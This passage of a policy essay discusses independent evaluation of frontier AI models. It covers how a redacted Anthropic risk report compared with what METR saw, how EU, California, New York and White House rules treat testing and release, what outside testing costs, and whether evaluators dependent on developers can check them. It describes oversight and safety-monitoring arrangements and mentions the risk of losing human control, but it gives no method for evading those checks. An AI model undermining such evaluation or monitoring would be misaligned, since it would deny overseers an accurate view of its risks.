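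The third compromise is to give regulators or evaluators the full report and the public a summary. Its weakness is that the public depends on how the summary is worded. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

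The public sentence was true as far as anyone knew, but a reader could still have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which it could say only because it had read both versions. A summary is therefore safer when someone who has seen the full report has to confirm that the summary gives a fair impression.

METR's recent agreements contain a modest version of this. They allow METR to disclose whether a company used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed anything else important to the conclusions. The November assessment stated that material important to its conclusions had been removed. Readers still couldn't check METR's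 reasoning there, but they knew how much of it they were taking on trust.

### What the rules require

The rules in force mostly concern disclosure. Only the European rules give an authority a clear way to stop a model on safety grounds.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who tests | What the public gets | Can a failed test stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding law | The developer and, with exceptions, independent outsiders | Summaries where they help to assess or reduce the risk | Yes |
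| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Not by itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer | Much the same as in California | Not by itself |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines in December and January | An internal team and an external auditor | A roadmap for safety controls | Only if the company decides to stop |

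The safety chapter of the EU code applies to the most powerful models. Developers that sign it promise to test a model themselves and to have independent evaluators test it too. They may skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched and can't find anyone qualified. They send a full report to the European Commission's AI Office, and promise not to release a model unless they judge its risks acceptable under a definition that each company writes for itself, within limits.

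The EU's AI Act, which underlies the code, binds companies even if they don't sign the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

California's law leaves testing to the developer. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a frontier model must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must summarise its assessment of those risks and disclose how far it used outside evaluators, though it doesn't have to use any. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety if published. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking its own framework. A promise in the framework to hold back dangerous models therefore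 has some legal force, though less if the wording is vague.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill in 2025, which would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The final act does set up an office to oversee developers and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

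Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September 2026, but it had no dates until this month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a public timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance.

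A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The pledges set no deadline for an auditor to finish its work, and none of the pledges with dates commits a company to publish the findings or to hold back a model that does badly.

Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none was law as of 4 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison on the news site Transformer, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it arrange evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers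 liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Most of that bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

If a regulator can only block models, a staff shortage may let a dangerous one go on sale before anyone has looked at it. If models need approval before sale, the same shortage delays harmless ones, and their developers complain until more staff are hired. The case for requiring approval is strongest for harms that can't be undone.

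Developers are also trying to shape these laws. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it is better than no bill, given how much state law it would override. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the draft better. He also said that Anthropic had supported California's law and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

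### Cost, timing and dependence

The fixed cost of outside testing falls hardest on small companies. Suppose six embedded evaluators cost $500,000 a year each, or $3 million in total. That is 0.6 per cent of revenue for a company at California's revenue threshold, but 15 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $20 million. Requiring outside testing of every developer would therefore protect the largest ones from competition, even if that was not the intent.

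Lawmakers can avoid most of this by exempting small companies, as California does from its heavier duties. But a small company could train a dangerous model, and the exemption would still cover it. It would be better to base the duties on what the model can do, and to pay for small developers' tests from a fund that large developers contribute to. The fund would also help with the problem Anthropic admitted to when it hired Accenture.

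Money can't quickly produce more qualified testers. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If six companies hire auditors by the end of December, some may get firms that have never examined a frontier model.

Cotra makes a related objection, that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accountant can check a company's books because there are agreed rules for keeping them. But AI developers' claims about the loss of human control are too vague to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. An official standard written now might reward companies for passing tests that measure the wrong thing. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions first, as scientists do, and turn the results into standards later.

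She is probably right about standards for how safe a model must be. Standards for reporting can come sooner, because a tester doesn't need a theory of misalignment to state which model it tested, what it left out and who paid. Germany had a cement standard 26 years before Prussia had rules for reinforced concrete buildings, and the cement standard made later research easier to compare. Waiting also has a downside if models become much more capable in the meantime.

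The objection to auditors who depend on their clients is harder to answer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

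Some closeness between testers and developers is hard to avoid, because people who understand frontier models well enough to find their faults have often worked with the people who build them. Unpaid agreements and the right to disclose redactions help, and METR's reviews show that it is willing to annoy Anthropic. Kirkaldy took fees from the people whose beams he broke, but he had plenty of other customers, so an offended inventor could not have put him out of business. METR has only a few frontier developers to study, and would lose a large part of its subject if one of them withdrew access.

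Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor after a bad report because the law put the supervisor there, but METR's six evaluators are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them.
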